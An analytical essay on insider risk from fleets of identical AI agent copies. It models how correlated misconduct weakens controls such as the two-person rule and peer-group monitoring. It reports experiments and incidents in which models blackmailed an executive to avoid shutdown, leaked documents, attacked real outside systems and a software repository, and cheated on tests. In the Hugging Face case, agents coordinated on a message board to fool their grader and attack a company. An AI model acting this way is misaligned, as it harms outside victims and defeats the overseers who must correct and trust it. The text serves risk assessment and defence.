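The distinction matters over time, because two agencies that face the same p and the same ρ in the first year can face different risks later. Suppose the first agency believes there is a 1 per cent chance that its model has a bad disposition, which would make a tenth of the copies misbehave every year. Testing can settle whether it has. If each test has a one in ten chance of exposing the disposition, a model that had it would pass 100 tests in a row only about 3 times in 100,000. The second agency's model behaves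 well unless a certain event reaches the fleet, and that event has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. Clean tests that leave out the event give no evidence about it. After ten quiet years the danger is as great as before, and the chance of at least one bad year in the decade was almost 10 per cent.

### A workforce of 10,000

The effect grows with the size of the fleet. Let an organisation have 10,000 workers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of misconduct in a year. Both numbers are invented. The expected number of cases is 10, whatever the correlation. The variance of the number of cases, N, is

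Var(N) = np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of workers. If they are independent, the bracket equals 1 and the standard deviation is about 3, so most years bring between 7 and 13 cases. At ρ = 0.1 the bracket equals about 1,000 and the standard deviation is about 100.

Dividing n by the bracket gives the effective number of independent workers, n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. This is the size of an independent workforce whose share of offenders would be equally unpredictable. At ρ = 0.1 it is about 10.

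| ρ | Expected cases a year | Standard deviation | Chance that a given pair both misbehave | Effective number of workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 10 | 1 in 500,000 | 909 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 32 | 1 in 91,000 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 1 in 9,900 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 316 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |

If ten independent employees each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of misconduct in a year, nobody offends in about 99 years out of 100, and in the other year one person, a tenth of the office, does. The fleet of 10,000 copies in the earlier example, whose effective number is about ten, follows the same pattern, with no cases in 99 years out of 100 and about 1,000 in the other. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.1 even a million copies are equivalent to about ten independent workers. The fleet is a single risk only at ρ = 1, when nothing happens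 in 999 years out of 1,000 and all 10,000 copies misbehave in the other.

Correlations that look negligible can matter because misconduct is rare. The chance that two copies both fail doubles once ρ is about as large as p, which here is 0.001. The number of cases starts to vary noticeably more at an even lower ρ, about 1/n, or 0.0001. Either value would be hard to distinguish from zero in a test of a few hundred copies.

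Correlation does not raise the expected number of cases, so an organisation that cared only about the long-run average could ignore ρ. It also has the advantage of making years without a case far more common. With independent workers, about one year in 22,000 would pass without a case, compared with 99 in 100 for the example fleet. The full title of *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand* includes the phrase "the paradoxical advantages of uncertainty". An organisation that could not survive even one small incident should prefer the correlated fleet.

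Insider-risk teams are in a different position because their capacity is limited. If a team has enough staff for 20 cases a year and workers are independent, it faces more than 20 cases about once in 600 years. In the example fleet, the same team has no cases for 99 years and then faces 1,000 in one year, of which it can handle 20. Over the century it fails to handle 98 per cent of cases, although the yearly average is only half its capacity.

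Fleets with the same value of ρ can also behave very differently. An average of 0.001 and a correlation of 0.1 describe both the fleet that has 1,000 cases once a century and one that has five cases in an ordinary year and 2,000 once in 400 years. In most years, the second fleet would look reassuringly like a human workforce. Any record that exists today is so short that it would probably include none of the bad years of either fleet. *Reliability of systems with identically distributed correlated components* says that the vast majority of reliability engineers still leave correlation out by assuming independent failures, an assumption it calls "generally untenable".

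### What happens to each control

The two-person rule loses most of its strength at ρ = 0.1. If one copy would abuse a power, the chance that its partner would too is about 1 in 10, compared with 1 in 1,000 for independent workers, so a second signature makes abuse only about ten times less likely instead of a thousand times. Requiring a third copy reduces the probability by only another factor of ten, because in a bad year each extra copy still has a 1 in 10 chance of misbehaving too. The chance that all three misbehave is 1 in 100,000 in the example fleet, compared with 1 in a billion for independent workers.

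The rule is also meant to catch honest mistakes, and shared weights can weaken it there too. If a human operator misreads a procedure, a partner may have read it correctly, but two copies that learned the same wrong procedure in training will both approve it. However, the partner copy's task is to check, and it may have different instructions and see different documents, so its errors could be less correlated with those of the copy it checks than if both were doing the same job. The size of this difference would need to be measured.

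Separation of duties works somewhat better. A copy that can order equipment but has no authority to pay for it cannot complete a fraud alone, however many other copies share its disposition. The split also gives the copies different work, which may keep a trigger from reaching all of them. That protection disappears if the trigger is in material they share. An ordering copy and a payment copy both read the supplier's invoice, so a misleading passage in it can affect both. Unlike human colluders, the two copies need not exchange messages that investigators could find.

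Coworker reporting depends on how many witnesses would speak up. If ten colleagues see an act of misconduct and each independently has an even chance of staying silent, the chance that nobody reports it is 1 in 1,024. If the ten are copies that share a disposition, with even odds that it is to report misconduct or to overlook it, there is a one in two chance that nobody reports it and otherwise all ten do. Copies of a model that reliably reports misconduct would therefore be excellent witnesses, and an agency can test for that before it relies on them. The danger is greatest when the flaw that causes the misconduct also makes it look acceptable to the copies that see it.

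Peer-group baselines fail gradually as more copies drift together. In the earlier example of an office that averages 40 downloads a day, a lone worker who downloads 200 files is 8 standard deviations above the average. If the workers are copies and a growing share of them download 200 files each, their downloads raise both the average and the spread against which the software measures them. When 1 per cent of the copies do it, each is about 6 standard deviations above the average. When 10 per cent do, the figure is 2.8, and an alarm set at 3 does not go off. When half do, it is about 1, and when all do, none of them is an outlier.

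An agency can fix this by comparing the fleet's current downloads with its past downloads. If 1,000 copies normally vary independently around 40 files a day, their average should move by less than one file from day to day. If a tenth of them began to download 200 files, the average would rise to 56, which would stand out at once. This method produces more false alarms, however, because a new operation also raises everyone's downloads. A model upgrade may also change every copy's behavior overnight, leaving the agency without a useful record for comparison.

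Removing the copy that misbehaved achieves little when the cause lies in the weights. In a bad year, nine copies in ten would do nothing wrong, but the agency cannot keep those and dismiss the rest, because all the copies have the same weights. It has to suspend the model and lose the work of the whole fleet. Restoring an earlier version is less disruptive if the fault arrived with an upgrade, but that version may react the same way if an outside event triggered the misbehavior.

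If investigators examine one copy at random and find that it has misbehaved, they should expect about 1,000 other offenders in a fleet of 10,000 at ρ = 0.1, compared with about 10 among 10,000 independent workers. An alarm that could have come from any copy is weaker evidence of other offenders than misbehavior found in a random check. In the fleet that has five cases in an ordinary year, the first alarm of the year is no reason to suspend anything. An agency therefore has to decide beforehand how many cases, and how similar, would justify stopping the fleet.

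### A floor under the risk of a fleet

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, give the most developed version of this argument for AI agents. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but the paper is preliminary and presents only their own views. They start from banking, where a bank that lends to thousands of unrelated borrowers can predict its losses well because some borrowers' good luck offsets others' bad luck. If the borrowers all depend on one employer, lending to more of them doesn't make losses more predictable. Nagaraj and Lee treat a fleet's dependence on one model as the same kind of exposure.

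In the chapter on fleets, each agent's harm is the sum of a common shock and the agent's own failures. The shock might be a bad model update or a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to ignore its safeguards). It either happens or doesn't, and if it does, it affects the whole fleet at once. The measure of danger is expected shortfall, the average loss across the worst few per cent of cases. This suits insider risk because it covers the days when an organisation is most likely to be overwhelmed.

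Their illustration sets the shock at one unit of harm per agent. The shock occurs 3 per cent of the time, and each agent's own failures cause 0.15 units of harm on average. The expected loss per agent is therefore 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18. In a very large fleet, the harm from the agents' own failures averages out to 0.15 per agent, so losses vary only with the shock. The worst 5 per cent of cases then include every occurrence of the shock, which is present in three-fifths of them. The average loss in these cases is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, more than four times the expected loss. In a simulation with up to 2,048 agents, this average settled at 0.752. Without the shock, it would fall towards 0.15 as the fleet grew.

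This is again the effect of a shared trigger, expressed as loss instead of the probability that a pair fails. Nagaraj and Lee prove that a floor above the expected loss exists for any common shock of this form, however large the fleet becomes. But this conclusion follows almost directly from the proof's assumptions that a shock reaches the whole fleet and that the agents' failures are otherwise independent. The proof doesn't establish how often a shared model produces such a shock. They chose every number for illustration, and they concede that the most important one may be impossible to estimate because an organisation may have had only one fleet-wide event, or none.

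A separate simulation in the paper shows how much the size of the effect depends on such choices. Nagaraj and Lee calculated the buffer a firm would need per agent to cover all but the worst 1 per cent of outcomes. It was $2,245 for a single agent, $153 for each of 256 independent agents, and $782 for each of 256 agents on one model. The buffer for agents on one model was about five times that for independent agents, but still about two-thirds lower than for a single agent. The simulation therefore shows a partly shared risk, although Nagaraj and Lee write elsewhere in the paper that such a fleet gets no benefit from its size. They chose the strength of the sharing instead of measuring it in real agents.

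Monitoring cannot always make up for what testing misses, because some harm is irreversible. An agency that detects a leak of informants' names an hour later cannot make the recipient forget them. Nagaraj and Lee show that detecting such harm after the fact does not lower the floor. The organisation can lower it only by taking away the agents' power to do the harm, as need-to-know restrictions do, or by reducing the share of the fleet that the shock can reach, for example by installing a new model version on a few copies at a time. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, the floor for irreversible harm is 0.304 units when the whole fleet is exposed, and the same formula gives 0.157 when half of it is.

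This result also assumes that no reviewer can stop the action before it happens. Where an agency can hold an outgoing message until someone has checked it, monitoring prevents some of the harm. Nagaraj and Lee accept, in their analysis of a single agent, that their conclusion weakens in proportion to the share of actions that review can block. An agency could therefore lower the floor by delaying sensitive actions for review, provided the checker doesn't have the same blind spots as the agent.

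### Accumulation risk

Insurers face the same problem across many customers. They can cover burglaries cheaply because one burglary does not cause another, but a hurricane can damage many houses along a coast in one night. Accumulation risk is the possibility that one cause will produce losses for many policyholders at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) applies the idea to AI agents. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from a larger market for such insurance. The other contributors come from insurers, AI developers, universities and research groups.

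People who hold this view worry mainly about concentration. Three providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for over 80 per cent of deployments, so a flaw in one provider's model could quickly reach every application built on it. They cite a real case in which a change in disposition reached many users at once. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later after many people found that it flattered users and reinforced their delusions. Nobody had attacked the model, and OpenAI had made the change on purpose. The episode also shows that a developer can reverse a shared fault quickly once people notice it, but flattery in a public chatbot is much easier to notice than a slow leak from a closed network.

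Trout and colleagues also list weaknesses that several providers' models could share, such as a jailbreak that works on all of them or a flaw in the software that connects agents to their tools. So far, researchers have only demonstrated such attacks, and none has lasted or caused a major loss. Trout and colleagues judge that accumulation risk from AI is currently low, or manageable through policy terms, but expect that to change quickly as companies give agents more important work. Their position is more moderate than Nagaraj and Lee's. The insurers treat correlation as something that varies with the market and that they can measure, for example by tracking the share of deployed agents that depend on the same few providers.

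For now, insurers exclude some losses from coverage, such as those from a large failure at a model provider, and limit payouts to tens of millions of dollars. The customer bears any loss that is excluded or above the limit. A military agency that runs its own fleet is in the customer's position, and it cannot use a contract to avoid the consequences of a leak.

Trout and colleagues name two factors that make correlated failure within one provider less likely. Providers maintain several families of models that fail in different ways, such as small fast models and slower ones that reason at length. Most application developers also keep a backup from another provider, so one company's failure wouldn't stop every application. Trout and colleagues add that developers rebuild much of the technology every few months, so losses from a hidden flaw have less time to build up.

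These factors offer less protection against misconduct than against breakdowns. Having access to several model families helps an agency only if it spreads its work among them, and the agents that do one job in one department will often all run on the same model. Whether different models fail independently is also in dispute. Frequent rebuilding can introduce new flaws. A backup is useful once someone knows the main model has failed. An outage makes that obvious within minutes. But a fleet that leaks a little information in each routine summary keeps delivering its work on time, so nobody has a reason to switch to the backup.

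## The view that circumstances make copies differ, and what tests show

A fleet behaves as a single risk only if its copies react alike to the same event. There is a good case that they often won't, because their tasks and histories differ and their output is partly random.

At a military headquarters, one copy of a model might schedule lorry repairs while another summarises intelligence reports. The scheduler may never see anything worth leaking. Even if both read the same alarming bulletin, the scheduler has instructions to deal only with lorries, while the analyst may have instructions to report anything unusual. On this view, an agency with 10,000 copies in 200 jobs has closer to 200 kinds of insider than to one, and most copies of each kind will behave well on any given day.

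*Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) offers a theory that fits this view. It describes a chatbot as playing a character suggested by the conversation so far. Its example is the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. A person chooses the object at the start, but a model need not. If a user asks the model to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. By the same reasoning, two copies with identical weights might play different characters, such as a cautious clerk and a zealous whistleblower. But training makes some characters far more likely than others, and a shared system prompt gives every copy the same role.

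### The blackmail experiments

The experiments that did most to make models look like possible insiders also show how much their behaviour depends on the situation. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers control of email accounts in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. The team ran each condition 100 times. When threatened with shutdown and assigned a goal that conflicted with the company's plans, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, according to VentureBeat, a technology news site. The rate was 80 per cent for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Models almost never resorted to blackmail in control runs, which had neither the threat nor the conflict.

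Each model had the same weights in both sets of runs, so the whole difference comes from the circumstances. This supports the view that a model has no single rate of misconduct. It gives less support to the idea that copies will differ from one another, because 96 out of 100 runs ended the same way under the worst circumstances.

In a second scenario, closer to military work, the models worked for a defence contractor and had access to sensitive blueprints. All 16 leaked confidential documents in at least some runs when their goal conflicted with the company's new direction, even if nobody had threatened to replace them. In a variation of the blackmail scenario, some models resorted to blackmail even without a goal conflict, when they faced only replacement by a newer model with the same objectives. Explicit instructions not to endanger people or exploit personal affairs reduced blackmail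 from 96 to 37 per cent.

These figures come from scenarios that researchers designed to provoke misconduct. Lynch told VentureBeat that permission barriers largely kept the systems of that time from taking such actions, and the team had seen no such behaviour in real use. Summerfield and colleagues (2025) criticised this kind of research as anecdotal and lacking proper controls. The results are also harder to interpret because Claude blackmailed far more often in runs where it concluded that the scenario was real than in runs where it suspected a test.

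### Which circumstances change the rate

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to answer the criticism about controls in *Propensity Inference* (2026). They built 11 simulated workplaces, some adapted from Lynch's, in which a model had a chance to do something its users would disapprove of. In one, an email assistant could leak details of an espionage operation in reply to a forged request from the US Department of Justice. In another, a security analyst could fail to report that an AI system had copied itself to an outside machine. The team varied 12 features of these workplaces independently and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models.

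In the earliest versions of the tests, the team typically saw no misconduct, and they had to alter the scenarios until some appeared. Much of that misconduct was fairly benign. They therefore put little weight on the absolute rates and studied how each feature changed them.

Four features had the largest effects. Two were whether the system prompt gave the model a goal and whether that goal conflicted with what people in the scenario wanted. The other two were a warning against actions that humans would disapprove of and an instruction on whether to act independently or consult people. The date, the amount of irrelevant text and a threat to replace the model mattered less. More capable models tended to be more sensitive to goal conflict, although individual models varied a lot.

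The team expressed these effects as changes in the odds of misconduct. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1 per cent to about 2 per cent, and a rate of 33 per cent to 50 per cent. Among 1,000 copies, a change of wording that doubled the odds would add about 10 cases on a day when the rate was 1 per cent, and about 170 on a day when some event had already pushed it up to a third.

These results weaken the claim that circumstances make copies differ. Goals and instructions had the largest effects, but they usually come from the system prompt, which copies in the same job share. They therefore create differences between jobs and make copies within a job more alike. Irrelevant text, which varies from copy to copy, had a smaller effect.

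Long histories are more likely to make copies differ. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's investigation of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept describing the internet as a simulation for almost the whole session.

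Anthropic later showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from that session without the preceding context. Those copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems, while the copy in the incident had clearly recognised such evidence in only 1 per cent of its actions. The copies had the same weights and saw the same evidence, but reached opposite conclusions because the one in the incident had already spent hours hacking.

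The researchers also restarted the model from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, in 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier, and in none without a reminder. So two copies with identical instructions can behave differently because one has read them more recently.

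Sampling alone made less difference in another of the incidents. An unreleased research model had attacked several outside companies, recognised the name of one of them, and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the session from that point, the model backed down within ten turns in only 5.5 per cent of replays, so other copies would rarely have done what this one did. But when the researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, it backed down every time, and when they replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, it never did. Chance makes copies differ most when the rate of a behaviour is near 50 per cent, and not at all when it is 0 or 100 per cent.

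Anthropic's investigation also contains evidence of copies acting alike. In one of the four incidents, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 all attacked the same real company because it shared a name with the fictional target. This shows that copies working separately can make the same error and harm the same victim, though it doesn't show what share of runs would do so, because these runs were found only because they went wrong. In a note on sample sizes, Anthropic writes that "multiple draws from the same actions highly correlate". Copies that start from the same history have the same rate of a given behavior, even when that rate differs from the model's average.

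### Clean runs of models that sometimes misbehave

Even the worst-behaved models commit no serious misconduct in most runs. In July 2026, AISI was comparing seven models on breaking into two simulated computer networks. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer rejected the code.

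| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21 per cent) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3 per cent) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The figure of nine runs for Mythos 5 comes from subtraction. This means 34 copies of Mythos 5 stayed within bounds on the same kind of task, with the same weights and an open internet connection. One agent took most of the actions, in a sustained effort.

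The runs differed partly because their circumstances did. In some, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, and AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. The faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because other agents misbehaved with a correct one. The runs were also not fully separate, since some agents found and used what earlier ones had left online.

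AISI then built a simulation to test other models for the same kind of attack. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. It still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to put everything except the listed local systems out of bounds.

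AISI found milder misconduct in every model it checked for cheating, which means taking out-of-scope or forbidden actions to finish a task. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent.

Newer models are not consistently better or worse. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30 per cent. For OpenAI's models, the result depends on who did the testing. AISI found Astra more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI reports that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions in realistic office and browsing tasks. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software-security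 company Socket, quotes OpenAI's figures that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra 0 per cent. An agency therefore can't take a model's rate from one test and apply it to every job.

Copies differ less in capability than in conduct. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in a later AISI exercise on a hardened network, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The network had no human defenders, and AISI had again disabled the safeguards. Still, if a fifth of a fleet misbehaved, its victims could not count on many of those copies being incompetent.

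### Why a rate is not a correlation

These clean runs do not show that copies are nearly independent, because their correlation also depends on whether a trigger reaches them separately or together.

If a trigger has a 1 per cent chance of occurring in a year and makes 80 per cent of the copies it reaches misbehave, each copy's chance of misconduct that year is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. If the trigger reaches copies independently, for example because each finds its own compromising file, the probability that two particular copies both misbehave is 0.008 × 0.008 = 0.000064. If it reaches all of them at once, the probability is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0064, a hundred times higher.

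| | Trigger strikes copies separately | Trigger reaches all copies at once |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one copy misbehaves in a year | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Chance that two particular copies both do | 0.000064 | 0.0064 |
| Correlation between copies (ρ) | 0 | about 0.8 |
| Cases among 1,000 copies | about 8 in a typical year | none in 99 years out of 100, about 800 in the other |

A laboratory test would give the same 80 per cent in both columns, because the researchers put every run into the triggering situation and count how many go wrong. The test doesn't measure how often the trigger occurs at work or how many copies it reaches each time.

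The general formula for ρ becomes simple in this case. If the shared trigger occurs with probability q, a share r of the copies respond to it, and copies otherwise behave, then

ρ = r(1 − q) / (1 − qr)

When the trigger is rare, q is close to zero, so the correlation ρ is about equal to r, the share of copies that respond. The 29.2 per cent that AISI measured for Astra would give a ρ of about 0.29 if the same situation reached a whole fleet one year in a hundred. At that value, even a very large fleet is as unpredictable as three or four independent workers, although 7 in 10 of its copies would do nothing wrong in the year the situation arose. Safety instructions that cut blackmail from 96 to 37 per cent would more than halve the number of offenders but still leave ρ near 0.37.

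Ordinary misconduct lowers ρ without reducing the number of cases in a year when the trigger occurs. If 1 per cent of copies also misbehave in years without the trigger, ρ in the example falls from 0.8 to about 0.35, because more of the cases arise separately. An agency with 1,000 copies would still face about 800 cases in a trigger year.

Differences between jobs do help, so the view that circumstances matter has a practical use. If half the fleet does work in which the trigger has no effect, the correlation between two copies picked at random falls to about 0.4. But it stays at 0.8 between two copies in the vulnerable job, and an agency would most naturally pair those copies under a two-person rule. Pairing copies from different jobs, with different instructions and reading material, might protect more if the trigger has no effect in one of the jobs, which the agency would have to test.

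### What can reach every copy at once

Mistakes by the organisation are the best-documented shared cause. All the Claude incidents occurred in exercises that the same evaluation partner had built, with internet access left open by accident. OpenAI points out that nobody had explicitly told the agents in AISI's runs what internet use was allowed, and AISI regards this as a possible contributing cause. An instruction can be left out of a system prompt without any attacker being involved, and a single edit that omits it affects every copy that uses the prompt.

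A policy announcement can do the same. In the blackmail experiments, the models reacted to news that the company had changed direction or planned to replace them, and real organisations send such news to everybody. If an agency ended its contract with one developer, every copy that read office mail might learn of it the same morning. Järviniemi found that goal conflict had the larger effect, which suggests that a new mission that conflicts with the copies' existing goals could be more dangerous than a replacement notice.

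A model update reaches all copies too, as with the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew. A new version can change the rate substantially. It improved from about 80 per cent in Mythos 5 to about 30 per cent in Mythos 5.1. An agency can at least choose when to install an update.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. It is in the weights, so every copy has it. An attacker can plant one by poisoning, which means getting doctored documents into the training data. A 2025 study by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of doctored documents needed stayed roughly constant as the models grew, which suggests that such attacks "may be easier than previously believed", as AISI summarises it. The backdoor in that study only made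 models produce gibberish, so the result does not show that it is as easy to plant a tendency to leak files or sabotage work.

The 1 per cent in the example also does not apply to a backdoor, because it is based on the trigger occurring by chance, and an attacker chooses when to use it. Every copy would pass its tests until then, and the attacker would probably wait until many copies were reading the same document and the agency most needed to keep them running.

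Some malicious inputs work without any tampering in training. By the end of 2025, AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Its testers needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak, an input that unlocks many kinds of forbidden request, up from minutes several generations of models earlier. Copies share weights and usually safeguards, so a jailbreak that works on one copy is likely to work on the rest, although it may be less effective on copies with different instructions. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

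Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI reports that Astra is significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at resisting prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads. The attacker also has to get the text in front of many copies. On a closed network where each copy sees only what its job requires, that may be harder than finding the jailbreak.

### Measurements that are missing

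These experiments measured r, the share of runs that go wrong once a model is in a given situation, in situations that researchers had invented or created by accident. None of them measured ρ. For a real fleet, q depends on how often triggering events happen in its work. Only the organisations that run fleets have the logs to estimate that frequency, or to count how many copies each event reaches.

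Researchers could learn more from tests than they have so far. They could send one announcement to hundreds of copies that already have different jobs and a week of different work behind them, and count how many respond. They could also measure how often a second copy approves a harmful action that the first has proposed. The two-person rule depends on this rate, and the overall rate of misconduct can't be used in its place.

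Adding more copies to the usual tests would not help much. A thousand copies in the same event give a precise value of r for that event but only one observation of how events differ. If 1 event in 100 is a trigger, researchers would need to stage 299 different events, each with at least two copies, to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one trigger. AISI's 122 runs all belonged to one evaluation, and the recorded misconduct fell within four days.

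Järviniemi and colleagues varied goals, instructions and threats independently, which is the right way to measure each one's effect on a model. In a real fleet these circumstances are not independent, because one office may write the instructions for thousands of copies and change them all at once. The team has published its transcripts, so others could calculate how alike the runs were under matching conditions, but how often conditions match at work depends on the organisation that runs the fleet.

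## What copies do when they can see each other act

Copies can misbehave together without any contact if they share a common cause, such as the same weights or the same trigger. Copies that can see one another's work may also misbehave through contagion, in which one copy breaks a rule, others see or hear about it, and some follow.

An agency can stop contagion by keeping its copies apart, but separation does not fix a flaw in the weights. Unlike a common cause such as this flaw, contagion also raises the long-run number of cases. Suppose each copy that misbehaves leads R others, on average, to do the same. One original case then grows to an average of 1 + R + R² + … cases, which equals 1/(1 − R) if R is below 1. One case becomes two when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the misconduct can spread to every copy that would follow.

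To measure contagion, researchers must compare copies that see others misbehave with copies in the same situation that see nothing. The largest real incident provides no such comparison, but a few experiments do.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account of how the agents behaved. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning.

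The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are unintentionally impossible to complete in the prescribed way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in a software store they all used.

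On the evening of July 8, one agent left a request for help in what became an improvised message board. Within three hours, 53 agents were posting there. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents spent most of their effort trying to fool the program that would mark their work. They soon found a way to work out the flags, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the program would also check their transcripts for cheating. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags. On July 11, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the marking program worked. The share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one agent confirmed a first success.

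Such a steep rise looks like contagion, but other parts of the record point to a shared disposition. Agents had already used a similar board in June. OpenAI says it erased that board on July 6, and new copies had built two more within two days. There were two because the agent that started the main one did not know that others had set one up about five hours earlier.

Smaller inventions followed the same pattern. On July 9, one agent created a personal mailbox, which nobody used. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox, and others copied it. The copies tended to come up with the same ideas separately, and agents that had not yet had those ideas then picked them up from the board.

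Wijk and colleagues also noticed that agents immediately understood messages that seemed to give too little context. They suggest this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. If so, shared weights make contagion easier, in addition to making separate copies fail in the same ways.

### Three ways to count who joined

About 700 agents joined the attack. Whether that is a small share or nearly all of them depends on which agents are counted.

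| Group | Number of agents | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Agents OpenAI launched | Tens of thousands | A few per cent at most |
| Agents that used the board, July 8 to 13 | About 1,200 | About 58 per cent |
| Agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90 per cent |

The first share is low partly because most agents never found the board. The 1,200 include agents that had stopped running before the attack or arrived as it was ending. The 533 give the best indication of what a copy did once it was in contact with the others and could join, though some agents counted as "joined" may have taken part only briefly.

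None of these figures is the rate for agents with impossible tasks and no board. OpenAI selected the main set of transcripts by searching for signs of contact with the board, so the investigators could not see how often isolated copies tried something similar. The figure of over 90 per cent therefore combines the effect of the shared task and weights with the effect of contact, and no one can separate the two.

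Nearly all the agents in the attack were copies of one model. About 95 per cent ran on a research model that OpenAI calls a "highly-persistent internal model" and did not intend to release. The other 5 per cent or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had not built either model to demonstrate dangerous behaviour.

Sol's copies may have been less inclined to join the attack than the research model's. The main set of transcripts contains 1,074 from the research model and 122 from Sol. If 5 per cent of the 700 attackers were Sol copies, about 35 of the 122 joined, or 29 per cent, compared with about 62 per cent of the research model's copies. These figures are rough, and Sol's copies may have had less opportunity to join because of when they ran.

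### The agents' reasons and roles

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most transcripts contained several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the marking program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure that agents could share | 66 |
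| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The most common reason came from the test itself. Nearly all of these agents wanted to get past the marker, and many would have wanted to even if they had never met another agent. Only about a quarter cited an assignment, and about a fifth cited a wish to help. Agents that already had a motive may have mainly used the board to learn where to go and what worked. Still, one agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". The investigators did not have time to check the classification in detail, and an agent's stated reasons may leave out the influence of its peers.

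The copies took on different roles despite their nearly identical origins. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newer agent sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10 per cent of those on the board while it was active. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work traceable to it. It also appointed recruiters, which looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin their chances of passing.

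Other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face and assigned participants to separate "lanes". The agents developed rules for claiming a job, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan. After some cases of mistaken or suspected impersonation, 19 agents began to sign messages cryptographically. Differences in task, remaining budget and arrival time were enough to make one copy a coordinator and another a volunteer, without any difference in weights.

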